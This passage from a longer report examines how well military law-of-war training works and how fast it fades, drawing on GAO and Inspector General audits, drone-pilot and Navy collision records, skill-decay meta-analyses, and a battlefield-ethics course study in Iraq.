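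Exercises had a similar gap. Joint Staff observers watched four joint exercises by the two commands in 2019 and 2020, and none required the staff to deal with a possible violation that had already happened. Some exercises run by the special operations components did. In the Raven exercise, marines came across a possible unlawful killing by partner forces. The scenario continued over several days, until the unit commander reported the incident and a superior ordered an investigation.

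Central Command officials said they had concentrated on the law in planning and targeting. That is probably the better priority for someone like the operator at the airbase, because it is closer to the decision she has to make. The evaluation is therefore stronger evidence of what soldiers learn to do after a suspected violation than of how well they avoid one.

Both commands objected. Central Command argued that Pentagon policy did not require it to review every subordinate's training, that it lacked the resources to do so, and that its subordinate headquarters had their own experienced lawyers. Special Operations Command called the report "fatally flawed", saying that non-lawyers had assessed a legal programme with a checklist. It added that no directive specifies what the briefings must contain. The Inspector General's office answered that it assigns a lawyer to every evaluation, and that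 Central Command could delegate the reviews as long as it made sure they took place.

The complaint about checklists is partly fair. The evaluators could see that a slide was missing, but an instructor may have covered the subject aloud, and a complete set of slides would not prove that anyone had learned the material. However, the commands did not offer better evidence, such as test results.

### Interviews and self-reports

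The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the training of people who carry out air and artillery strikes in Africa and the Middle East. GAO's *DOD Law of War Policies* (2024) describes far more training than a yearly briefing. Soldiers take courses before deployment and study the law again in the theatre of operations. Since March 2023, Special Operations Command has required mission-specific training for those who approve strikes and for their support staff.

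The most useful practice took place in strike cells, the teams that direct the aircraft or artillery for a strike. Officials from two cells in Africa said they ran tabletop exercises every week, and a cell in the Middle East practised strikes with a virtual program every two weeks. Another cell rehearsed steering a missile away if a civilian walked into the target area after launch. In these drills, members must apply their knowledge of the weapon and the law under time pressure, much as the operator at the airbase must. Completion records for the annual course would not include the drills, so members' skills could be much fresher than their course dates suggest.

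GAO has less evidence on whether the training worked. It reviewed course content and watched one unit practise, but it asked officials whether the training was sufficient, and they generally said it was. One official with the task force fighting Islamic State said the pre-deployment course was not the best, because no lawyer was available and part of it was recorded, but that it covered the necessary points. Officials from the same task force said all deployed personnel would know how to identify and report a violation. They may be right, but they were judging training that their own organisation relied on, and GAO did not report testing the troops.

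The auditors could not compare training with violations either. They obtained records of 47 alleged violations by American personnel in the two regions between 2012 and 2022, but treated that figure as a minimum because some commands had not kept complete records. Testing whether allegations were more common among people with older training would require a full list of allegations as well as the training dates. Even then, an effect would be hard to detect from 47 cases in eleven years, among thousands of strikes.

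The DoD Inspector General (2026) found problems with self-reported progress in a related programme, the Pentagon's action plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan, adopted in August 2022, set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. Offices entered their own progress in a tracking tool. An official in the Pentagon's policy office told the Inspector General's evaluators that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the entries of the regional and functional commands against documents, but the evaluators could not confirm this because policy officials had refused them access to the tool.

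In their own assessment, the evaluators called an action "mostly complete" if more than half of the responsible organisations had finished it, were on track to finish it, or were late but still expected to finish by the deadline. An action could therefore count as mostly complete before any organisation had finished it. By this measure, seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete in February 2025 according to the report's main text, or six according to its appendix. None had been fully implemented by the deadline.

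Some of the unfinished work was training. The Army had reopened a school for "red teams", people who challenge a plan's assumptions and look for signs of mistaken identity before a strike. Its first course ran from August to October 2023. The special operations force that carries out the most sensitive missions had added training on cognitive bias to its rehearsals and deployment preparation. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had begun teaching a foundation course. After February 2025, when officials proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme, Army officials stopped funding the red-team instructors. People who took the red-team course still have it on their records, but they may have no refresher course to attend.

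The evaluators thought standard training was especially important because most of the major commands had not carried out strikes recently and had less experienced staff. These staff would have had little chance to maintain their course knowledge through work. The plan also called for skill identifiers, codes in personnel files that show who has a particular expertise, but the Pentagon did not finish them on time. In a sudden war, a commander without such codes would have trouble finding the people who had taken the training, let alone those who still remembered it.

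Stars and Stripes reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers that nine of the command's ten staff working on reducing civilian harm had moved to other jobs within a year. A Pentagon spokesman said that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal duties.

A former chief of harm assessments at the new centre called the 2026 report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the Inspector General's office after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. Both criticisms suggest that the office may have been too lenient, so they give little reason to doubt its finding that the Pentagon had completed none of the objectives.

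### Drone pilots with unfinished training

An older GAO audit, *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), used training records to examine drone pilots' training. In seven Air Force units, an average of 35 per cent of the pilots had completed the training for all the missions their units required. The rest had qualified as drone pilots but had not completed further training for at least one kind of mission. In every focus group GAO held with Air Force drone pilots, participants said their units had too few pilots to spare anyone for training.

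A pilot might spend every shift watching a road and still be out of practice at guiding a strike close to friendly troops. This resembles the deskilling that machines cause, except that it comes from the kind of work assigned. A record of hours on duty would not show either problem. GAO could see the gap because the Air Force recorded training for each kind of mission.

The Army did not have comparable figures. Its regular unit readiness reports did not have to include drone pilots' training, so Army leaders did not know how many pilots had finished it. Pilots told GAO they had trouble fitting in training because they spent so much time on guard duty, cleaning and mowing lawns. To produce more instructors, the Army had also waived course requirements for about 40 per cent of the pilots who attended its instructor course from the start of the 2013 fiscal year. A training flight would be logged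 the same way whether or not the instructor had met the usual requirements.

GAO did not choose the seven Air Force units at random, so the 35 per cent may not hold for the whole force, and the figures are now more than a decade old. They also cover mission training in general, so the share of pilots with gaps in their legal knowledge could have been higher or lower. The audit is better evidence that a service at war may neglect required training, even for the people who fire its weapons.

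### The collisions of 2017

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven American sailors died. On 21 August, another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both destroyers had their home port in Japan.

That September, GAO told Congress that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. A certification is the Navy's formal finding that a crew can carry out a particular kind of task, such as air defence or seamanship. The expired share was more than five times what GAO had reported in May 2015, and over two-thirds of the expired certifications had been expired for at least five months. The Navy scheduled dedicated training periods for ships based in the United States but not for those based overseas.

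The tracking worked in this case, since the Navy's own records showed that the certifications of crews in Japan had lapsed. Commanders sent the ships to sea anyway, often under written plans that were supposed to reduce the risk, whereas a drone pilot whose currency lapses needs an instructor.

The lapses do not prove what caused the collisions. The 37 per cent covers all the cruisers and destroyers in Japan. In its investigation of the Fitzgerald, the Navy blamed basic failures by the watch team, which did not keep a proper lookout, use its radars well or give way in time. More recent training might have prevented some of those failures, but fatigue or poor leadership can also cause them.

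The investigation of the McCain traced the accident more directly to what the crew did not know. As the ship approached a crowded strait before dawn, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, so he ordered another sailor to take over speed at the next console. The crew unknowingly moved steering to that console too, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. When the crew tried to slow down, they reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which helped turn the ship left, towards the tanker. They regained control after about three minutes, too late to avoid the collision.

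Navy investigators found that several people on the bridge lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, especially how to transfer control between consoles. Some of them were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose controls were significantly different, and the Navy had not trained them properly on the new ones. The officer most responsible for the ship's training standards did not fully understand the transfer procedure either. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency that investigated separately, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

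The sailors from the Antietam knew how to steer a ship, but some of what they knew did not fit the controls in front of them, a problem similar to outdated knowledge. An operator who moves between two versions of a targeting console could make the same kind of mistake, and a record of her last course would reveal the mismatch only if it showed which version she had used. The comparison is less useful for legal judgments. Investigators could establish afterwards which console controlled the steering, but lawyers who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

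### What a completion record proves

A clerk can enter a completion date in less than a minute, while a realistic drill for one operator takes a simulator, an instructor and perhaps an hour. An auditor without legal or technical training can compare the date with the rule, and two auditors should get the same answer. A fixed date also makes it harder for a commander to excuse a favourite or quietly skip an unpopular subject.

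Records are particularly useful for finding neglected training. GAO could count the Air Force's missed training and the Navy's expired certifications because both services had recorded them. For the Army's drone pilots, it had to rely much more on what pilots said in focus groups. A missing entry is also more informative than a present one because, unless a clerk made a mistake, it means the operator did not take the course. A commander can act on that without knowing anything about memory.

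A recorded training date proves much less than a missing one. Like the certificates under Directive 3000.09, it does not show what the operator still remembers. It also does not show whether the briefing was complete or the instructor qualified, and sometimes it does not even prove attendance. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes how officers certified mandatory training that their soldiers had not done, because they could not fit it all in. It cites an earlier count in which company commanders had 256 days available for training in a year and 297 days of required training. When the requirements exceed the time available, a completion rate of 100 per cent is reason to suspect that some entries are false.

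Adding mandatory courses would make this worse. A commander who doesn't have time for all the training has to skip some of it. The easiest to skip is training that the database doesn't record, which for a strike cell could be the weekly drill.

Better records would help more than additional courses. The Army already records a soldier's rifle score along with the date of the shoot, and it could do the same for an operator's last drill. The entry could also include her software version and the rules of engagement then in force. With that information, the database could have flagged the operator at the airbase on the day her unit installed the new classification software, four months before the cargo plane appeared. Services could also schedule each operator's next training based on her scores instead of the calendar.

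An operator's ability to find and read the raw track would be easier to score than her legal judgement. An instructor can time how long the operator takes to find the track and check whether she reads it correctly. To score legal judgement, the service's lawyers would first have to agree which decisions were acceptable in each staged case, and then regularly write new cases so that operators could not memorise the answers.

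## How fast trained skills and knowledge fade

To decide how often to retrain its operators, a service needs to know how quickly they forget. Psychologists have studied forgetting for more than a century, mostly with students and simple laboratory tasks, and three syntheses since 1998 have combined their results. In all three, people lost skill when they stopped using it. Estimates of how much and how steadily they lost it differ widely, and the largest synthesis leaves out most of what a law-of-war course teaches.

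### How a retention study works

In a typical study, a researcher trains a group to a set standard, tests its members, sends them away for a period without practice and then tests them again. The difference between the two average scores is the amount of skill lost. To compare a typing test with a flight simulator, researchers divide that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is an effect size, *d*:

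*d* = (average at second test − average at first test) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose forty operators classify 100 recorded radar tracks at the end of their course and get 80 right on average, with a standard deviation of ten. Six months later they average 70, so the effect size is *d* = (70 − 80) ÷ 10 = −1, where the minus sign indicates a loss. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

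Effect sizes are easier to picture as ranks. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a *d* of −1 puts the average operator at the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of the course, which means 84 per cent of those scores were better than hers is now. She gets 70 tracks right where she used to get 80, so her skill has fallen by one-eighth, not by 84 per cent.

The effect size also depends on how similar the trainees' scores were. If a course had brought all forty operators to nearly the same level, with a standard deviation of five points, the same ten-point loss would give a *d* of −2. A military course that trains everyone to one standard could therefore produce larger effect sizes than a student experiment, even if its trainees forgot no more than the students did.

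Researchers also have to decide which attempt at the second test to count. People relearn quickly, so an average over an hour of attempts reflects both what they forgot and what they relearned during the test. Only the first attempt matters for the operator at the airbase, because she has twelve seconds and no chance to practice first.

### The 1998 synthesis

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 data points from 53 articles on adults who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. The tasks included typing, instrument flying and finding a way through mazes. According to the abstract, losses ranged from a *d* of −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use. On a normal curve, −1.4 puts the average trainee at about the 8th percentile of the group's original scores. The article describes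 this as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which could easily be misread as an 8 per cent loss.

The detailed results are much less regular than the steady decline these two figures suggest. The researchers dropped 11 extreme data points and sorted the other 178 into eight intervals.

| Time without practice | Data points | *d* | Percentile of original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
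| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51st |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16th |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6th |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18th |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26th |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8th |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15th |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10th |

The loss after more than a year is −1.27 here, not −1.4, and it comes from only three data points. The researchers also report a correlation of −0.51 between the interval and *d*, but this is weak evidence that longer gaps do more damage. It uses only the eight rows of the table, and nearly all of it comes from the first row, which covers 45 people. Without that row, the correlation shrinks to about −0.07. The table is good evidence that people can lose a great deal within days, but it hardly shows whether they lose more in a year than in a month.

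Trainees presumably do not regain skill between the second week and the third month, although the table seems to suggest it. The rows cover different people, tasks and amounts of training. If the studies with two-week gaps used harder memory tasks than those with two-month gaps, retention would look worse after the shorter gap. Such differences are hard to separate from the effect of time when different studies cover different intervals.

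Following one group on one task removes most of this problem but creates others. Each test gives participants some practice, so if a group is tested after one, three and six months, the last test doesn't measure skill after six months without practice. People also drop out. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) includes a study that trained 13,176 people but tested only 726 at the first follow-up and 258 at the second. If the most motivated people came back, their scores would understate the loss. A better design trains everyone on the same task, then randomly assigns them to groups that are each tested once, after different intervals.

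The 1998 synthesis also found that cognitive skills, which involve perception, problem-solving and decisions, faded more (−1.15) than physical skills (−0.75). An operator with twelve seconds needs both accuracy and speed, and measures of accuracy declined more (−1.00) than measures of speed (−0.32). The researchers had expected this difference because trainees often reach perfect accuracy before they have fully learned a task. By contrast, they cite an earlier review of spaceflight skills, which found that the ability to finish within a set time faded faster than accuracy.

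Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the gap, because they counted that as practice. This matters most for the result on cognitive tasks, because thinking through a task helps more with cognitive skills than with physical ones. An operator who regularly talks through doubtful tracks with colleagues may therefore keep more of her judgement than the figure of −1.15 suggests, even if she never uses a console.

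### Workplace training

Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 effects from 35 manuscripts relevant to workplace training. It found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average trainee at about the 35th percentile of the original scores. Losses were minimal within a day (0.08) and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 after longer gaps, with no clear linear relation to time. A regression that controlled for other study features did link longer gaps to greater loss.

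The two syntheses share only eight articles, so they are largely separate evidence. Tatel suggests that Wang's smaller losses may reflect the narrower choice of tasks or the lack of long intervals. Wang's data included no gaps longer than 180 days, so −0.38 is a poor estimate of how much an operator forgets by the end of a twelve-month cycle.

Wang found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones, and the least in tasks that needed strength or movement but little thought. Supervising a battery from a console is much closer to the first kind.

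### The 2025 synthesis

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, is far larger than the 1998 synthesis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats time without practice as a continuous variable, while the 1998 synthesis sorted it into eight categories. On average, losses grew each month by 0.08 standard deviations for accuracy and by 0.06 for both speed and measures that mix the two. Trainees who did not use their skills lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. If those averages held for an operator who took a course once a year and did not practise in between, she would have less than half of her accuracy gain for nearly half of each year.

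The article grew out of Tatel's dissertation, which used a slightly larger set of effects and gives the whole calculation. For accuracy, the predicted loss follows a straight line:

*d* = −0.25 − 0.08 × months without practice

Before rounding, this gives −0.48 after three months, −0.72 after six, −1.18 after twelve and −2.12 after twenty-four. The operator at the airbase took her course eleven months ago. If she has not used an accuracy-based motor skill since then, the line predicts a change of about −1.1 in that skill, which would take her from the middle of her class to the 14th percentile. Someone who started at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 57th.

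The line summarizes many studies, and one person's forgetting may follow a different shape. Tatel also tried curves, but they did not improve the fit for speed or mixed measures. For accuracy, the curves that fit better implied that people sometimes regain skill without practice, so he kept the straight line. The line cannot continue indefinitely, since people cannot lose more than they learned. Long gaps are also still rare in the research. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year.

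Individual studies also lie far from the line, and time without practice explains only about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy losses between them. Given Tatel's estimate of the remaining variation, the true average change in accuracy after a year on a new task could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to slightly above zero. A service could use the line to argue that a year is a long time without practice, but not to choose between a refresher at eight months and one at ten.

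For law-of-war training, the main limitation is that Tatel included only tasks with a physical, non-verbal output, such as inserting a breathing tube or steering a vehicle, and excluded multiple-choice tests and spoken recitation. His criteria would probably cover finding the raw-track screen and pressing the override, but would exclude explaining why a track may be civilian.

Tatel's comparison with the 1998 synthesis suggests that knowledge may fade faster than motor skills at first. He applied the older method to studies published by 1998, but included only motor skills. For gaps of a week or less, the loss in accuracy was −0.13, whereas the 1998 average for one to seven days was −1.01. The older set included memory tasks such as learning nonsense syllables, which may account for much of its rapid early loss. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

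### Which tasks last longer

In Tatel's data, accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones. The monthly loss was smaller by 0.11 for real-world tasks and by 0.16 for military and transport tasks, both large differences compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08. Estimates from mazes and tracking games may therefore exaggerate how fast soldiers forget how to use a weapon. Skill at complex tasks also tended to last longer than skill at simple ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for every measure.

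That apparent advantage of complex tasks may come partly from how retention is tested. A complex task takes longer to perform, so people have time to remind themselves how it works during the test. An operator who has to judge a track in twelve seconds does not have that time.

Researchers also distinguish closed tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a definite end, from open ones, such as steering or problem-solving. Most older studies found that skill at closed tasks fades faster, and Wang's results agree. The 1998 synthesis found the reverse, and Tatel found a clear difference only for mixed measures. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes a study of instrument flying in which pilots' grasp of procedures declined more than their ability to keep the aircraft on course. If console skills fade in the same way, an operator is more likely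 to forget the order of menus than how to follow a moving track.

The instructions can also change the result. Accuracy scores held up better when researchers had told people to be accurate than when they had asked for speed or for both. An operator who hurries on the second test may make more mistakes without having forgotten anything, so a service that compares drill scores from two years should give the same instructions and time limit in both.

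### What slows the loss

Skill decay is a serious enough problem for armed forces that NATO set up a research group, HFM-292, to understand and reduce it. Many of the remedies researchers have tested are old and simple.

Overlearning is practice that continues after a trainee has first met the standard. If an operator needs ten attempts to classify a set of tracks without error and then does ten more, that is 100 per cent overlearning. Several older reviews treat overlearning as the most important influence on retention, but the 1998 synthesis could barely test this, because only 30 of its data points included the necessary information and most of those involved similar amounts of extra practice.

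In most of the individual experiments Gawron collects, people who practised more retained more. In one on balancing, students with 200 per cent overlearning did better after four weeks than students with none. In a simulated space mission, people who trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as people who trained for 120. The benefit may not last, however. On a tracking task, students with eight hours of practice were no better after two years than students with one hour. A longer initial course might therefore preserve an operator's skills for months without removing the need for refreshers.

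Spacing means dividing practice into sessions with gaps between them. Its benefit for learning facts is well established. Cepeda and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, gave them a review session up to three and a half months later, and tested them up to a year after that. Lengthening the gap before the review improved final recall up to a point, then reduced it. The best gap was longer when the final test was later. Older results for motor skills are mixed, and some of Gawron's studies found no advantage. Spacing therefore seems more promising for the rules of a law-of-war course than for the movements of a weapons drill.

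Testing people helps them remember, as well as showing what they have forgotten. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered more (81 per cent against 75). After a week, those who had tested themselves remembered more (56 per cent against 42). An instructor who replaced the second half of a law-of-war briefing with questions might get worse answers that afternoon but better ones the following week. The experiment measured memory for text, so it applies more to remembering the wording of a rule than to applying it when a track's identity is uncertain.

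Occasional use also slows decay. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell 0.06 less per month when people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap. Gawron reports that on one laboratory task, weekly rehearsal over six weeks worked better than a single warm-up after two weeks. In a 1976 study of Army personnel, refresher training improved performance on some tasks but not on others.

Rehearsal does not always need expensive equipment. In a 1969 experiment, sixty Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch station on a fully working panel, an unpowered panel or a reproduction. All three groups lost the same amount of skill and needed similar retraining. In a later study of a painting process with 83 steps, people practised either with pencil and paper or on the real controls, and neither group lost a significant amount of skill over 70 days. A unit could probably rehearse its menu sequence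 on a printed copy of the screen if it printed a new copy after each software update. Paper would be much less useful for practising how to read a moving track under time pressure.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In a case that Tatel recounts, the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and other early researchers needed less time to relearn such skills than to learn them. A 1972 review that Gawron quotes concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In a simulated spacecraft launch, people who had gone without practice improved after one practice run and were back to standard after five.

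Fast relearning greatly helps a reservist who has several weeks between call-up and deployment, but it does not help an operator who first discovers a gap in her skill when a track appears. If her unit began each shift with a few recorded tracks, she could make her poor first attempts on those, before any real aircraft was involved.

### Teams

Weapons crews often work in teams, and researchers know much less about how teams lose skills than about how individuals do. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, searched for papers on skill decay published since 2012 and found 67 on individuals but only three on teams. For their own experiment, they trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a simulated rescue after an explosion on an oil rig. In team missions, one student directed the rig workers,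 another the helicopters and the third the boats, while in individual missions each student controlled all three.

The students trained for five hours over two days and returned after an average of 73 days for a two-hour session. Working alone, they had averaged 141 out of 600 points at the end of training. They averaged 86 on their first mission back and 162 on their third, higher than before the break. Dividing the initial loss by the spread of the original scores gives a *d* of about −0.7. Differences between studies might explain the losses in the 1998 table, but they cannot explain this one, because the same people did the same task both times. Students who had been away longer lost more, about 0.6 points for each extra day.

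The loss in team missions depended on what the students did first when they returned. Teams whose members began with an individual mission lost about 35 points in their first team mission, or 15 per cent of their earlier score. Teams that went straight into a team mission lost 93 points, or 45 per cent. Doing a team mission first did not reduce the loss in individual missions, where scores fell by about 54 points either way. Arthur and colleagues think that students who worked alone had to relearn every role, while those in a team mission practised only one.

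A battery crew could easily copy this by having each member run a short drill alone before the crew drills together. The evidence is thin, though. Dropouts upset the planned balance, so only ten teams started with a team mission, compared with 17 that started with individual ones. The participants were undergraduates who had an instruction sheet on a second screen throughout, so a crew working from memory might lose more. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with three-person drone crews, in which coordination declined after ten weeks or less but soon recovered.

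### Whether legal judgement fades at the same rate

The syntheses give two reasons to expect law-of-war judgement to fade quickly. It is a cognitive task with almost no physical component, and it is closer to a test of accuracy than of speed because its quality depends on reaching an acceptable decision. If the 1998 averages applied, an operator's law-of-war judgement would fade faster than a soldier's memory of how to assemble a rifle. But 88 per cent of the data points behind those averages come from laboratory tasks, many of them with gaps in practice of a week or less. Unlike a list of nonsense syllables, the rule of distinction has a purpose, and a soldier who forgets its wording can work much of it out from that purpose.

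Research on formal education suggests that meaningful knowledge lasts longer. Custers (2010), in *Long-Term Retention of Basic Science Knowledge*, reviewed studies of school, university and medical students and estimated that people keep about two-thirds to three-quarters of what they learned after one year, and slightly less than half after two. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a psychology course over periods of more than ten years. They forgot names faster than concepts, and their knowledge of research methods hardly declined.

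A law-of-war course also mixes names, concepts and methods. By analogy, an operator might first forget specific details, such as which office receives reports of suspected violations or what evidence her rules of engagement require, but remember the general idea that she must not attack civilians. That idea is often not enough to decide a case. For example, it does not tell her whether an unanswered identification query justifies firing. A soldier may also have had only an hour's briefing, whereas the psychology students spent many months on their course.

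Moral habits might last longer still, because people use them every day. Someone who has had no law-of-war training for a year will still have often considered whether an action would hurt an innocent person, so in that sense her retention interval for ordinary moral judgement is close to zero. Everyday life offers much less practice in weighing the harm from an intercepted missile's wreckage against the damage the missile would have done, so this argument applies better to the duty of care than to proportionality.

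Studies of ethics courses are less encouraging. Weber (1990), in *Measuring the Impact of Teaching Ethics to Future Managers*, reviewed research on business students and found that their ethical awareness or reasoning generally improved after a course, but the improvement appeared short-lived. He warned that the studies were few and used inconsistent methods. Business students also don't face an enemy or danger, so their results could overstate or understate how well soldiers would retain such training. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that ethical training lasts just because it concerns values.

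The parts of an operator's competence probably fade at different rates, so one refresher interval may not suit them all. Operators may need to practise the menu sequence every month or so. In a 1972 study of spaceflight tasks that Gawron summarises, procedural performance had degraded strongly after one month, while continuous control held up reasonably well for three. Operators might remember the general principles of the law for a year or more. The research gives no comparable figure for how long they can still apply those principles to a doubtful track under time pressure, which is the skill that matters most at the airbase.

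An operator's self-assessment may be no better a guide to that skill than a written test. A 1973 study of private and commercial pilots, also in Gawron's review, found that neither their written quiz scores nor their ratings of their own skill were related to how well they flew on three test flights. Flying is more physical than judging a radar track, but an operator may likewise pass a quiz, feel confident and still make the wrong decision at the console.

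## The 2007–08 battlefield-ethics training study in Iraq

Soldiers can break the law of war even when they remember it, and if most violations happen this way, refresher courses that only restore knowledge will prevent few of them. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) is a rare attempt to measure whether training changes conduct in a war zone. It compared anonymous answers from soldiers in an American infantry brigade in Iraq before and after a short ethics course in the winter of 2007–08. Soldiers who answered afterwards admitted less misconduct and were much more willing to report a comrade, but those who had seen the most combat were still the most likely to mistreat civilians.

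### The Army's surveys of misconduct

The US Army had surveyed its soldiers in Iraq about stress and morale since 2003. In 2006 the American commander there asked the survey team to add questions about the treatment of civilians, after marines had killed 24 people in the town of Haditha the previous November. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Of the soldiers, 37 per cent said they had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13 per cent said they had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 36 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant.

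The Associated Press reported that officials had chosen the units most exposed to combat, so the figures probably overstate misconduct in the force as a whole. The news agency also said that slightly more than half of the soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, but Warner's team puts the figure at 44 per cent.

*Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) reports that about 80 per cent of the soldiers and marines had been trained in the proper treatment of non-combatants, yet about a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they were unsure how to respond. Stress also seemed to matter. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

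About one in ten troops had admitted mistreating civilians or their property, so an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* was too generous in saying that leadership and training had kept troops from acting on hostile thoughts. Congress asked for strategies to improve the training, and the Department of Defense replied with *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008).

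In the next survey, in 2007, soldiers considered their ethics training significantly more adequate. But they admitted about as much misconduct as before, and their willingness to report comrades stayed the same or fell, according to the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008). The only clear improvement was that fewer said their units "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Judging the training by soldiers' ratings alone would therefore have given a misleading impression of progress.

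### A course built on film clips

Major General Rick Lynch, who commanded the American division south of Baghdad, then ordered a new course for everyone under him. The division's psychiatrist led the design team, which also included a lawyer, a doctor, a personnel officer and a chaplain. Soldiers had complained that slide briefings did not work and said they wanted to hear from their own leaders.

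The team therefore used chain teaching, in which each leader teaches their direct subordinates, who then teach their own. Leaders received a script of discussion points and a disc of slides and film clips. They taught small groups of soldiers who fought together. Each group's session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and began with the Army's values and the basic principles of the law of war.

One clip, from *Platoon*, showed soldiers searching a village just after a fight, and the group discussed how to recognise early signs of losing control, such as cursing, pointless destruction or killing animals. A 25-second clip from *Black Hawk Down* raised the question of whether a child was a fighter. Other clips led to discussions of looting, care for wounded enemies, the current rules of engagement and reporting violations. Leaders were to connect the scenes to situations their unit was facing.

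Warner (2011) explains in *Engaged Leadership* that the division assigned the training to direct leaders rather than lawyers or chaplains because a soldier's immediate superior knows the soldier best and can say what the unit expects. Warner wanted soldiers to hold one another to those expectations even when no leader was present.

### Before and after

The brigade took the course between 11 December 2007 and 30 January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment. The researchers drew the "before" figures from the answers 397 of its soldiers gave to the Army's 2007 survey, three to four months into the deployment. For the "after" figures, they randomly selected 500 soldiers, 25 from each of 20 companies, and the 421 who agreed to take part filled in the survey three to four months after the course. The brigade's training logs showed that everyone had completed the course, but only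 96 per cent of the sample said they had.

| Soldiers' answers | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Unit "modifies" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% |
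| Unit "ignores" the rules of engagement | 3% | 2.6% |
| Faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would report a member for violating the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% |

Chance could explain the differences in hitting or kicking (24 soldiers before, 14 after) and in both answers about units' use of the rules of engagement. The other differences are too large to be due to chance. Support for torture to save a soldier's life also fell, from 39 to 27 per cent. Even after the course, more than a third of the soldiers would not commit to reporting a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person.

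### Other explanations for the improvement

Warner and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment in the middle of a war. The whole division took the course, so it had no untrained brigade for comparison. A similar brigade from another division, surveyed at the same two times, would have shown how much conduct was changing without the course. The surveys were also anonymous, so the researchers could not track individual soldiers from the first to the second. Thompson and Jetly describe the results as changes in the same soldiers' answers, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

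American deaths in Iraq fell from more than 120 in May 2007 to fewer than 30 in December. The researchers thought the second sample had seen more combat, since more of its members had fired their weapons (26 per cent against 19) and more had seen dead Americans (37 against 29). But soldiers counted events over the whole deployment, and the second sample had been in Iraq for about seven months longer. The share who had been under attack or in an ambush was almost the same in both samples, 51 per cent against 50. The brigade's later months may therefore have been calmer, which could have reduced misconduct even without the training.

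A smaller problem is that the two surveys may have covered periods of different lengths. The first asked about conduct since the start of the deployment, the second about the previous three months. Warner's team dates the first survey to August 2007, which would make the periods about equal, but the U.S. Army Medical Command says soldiers completed it between 2 September and 23 October. If so, some soldiers were reporting on up to five months of behaviour and had more time in which to damage property or hit someone.

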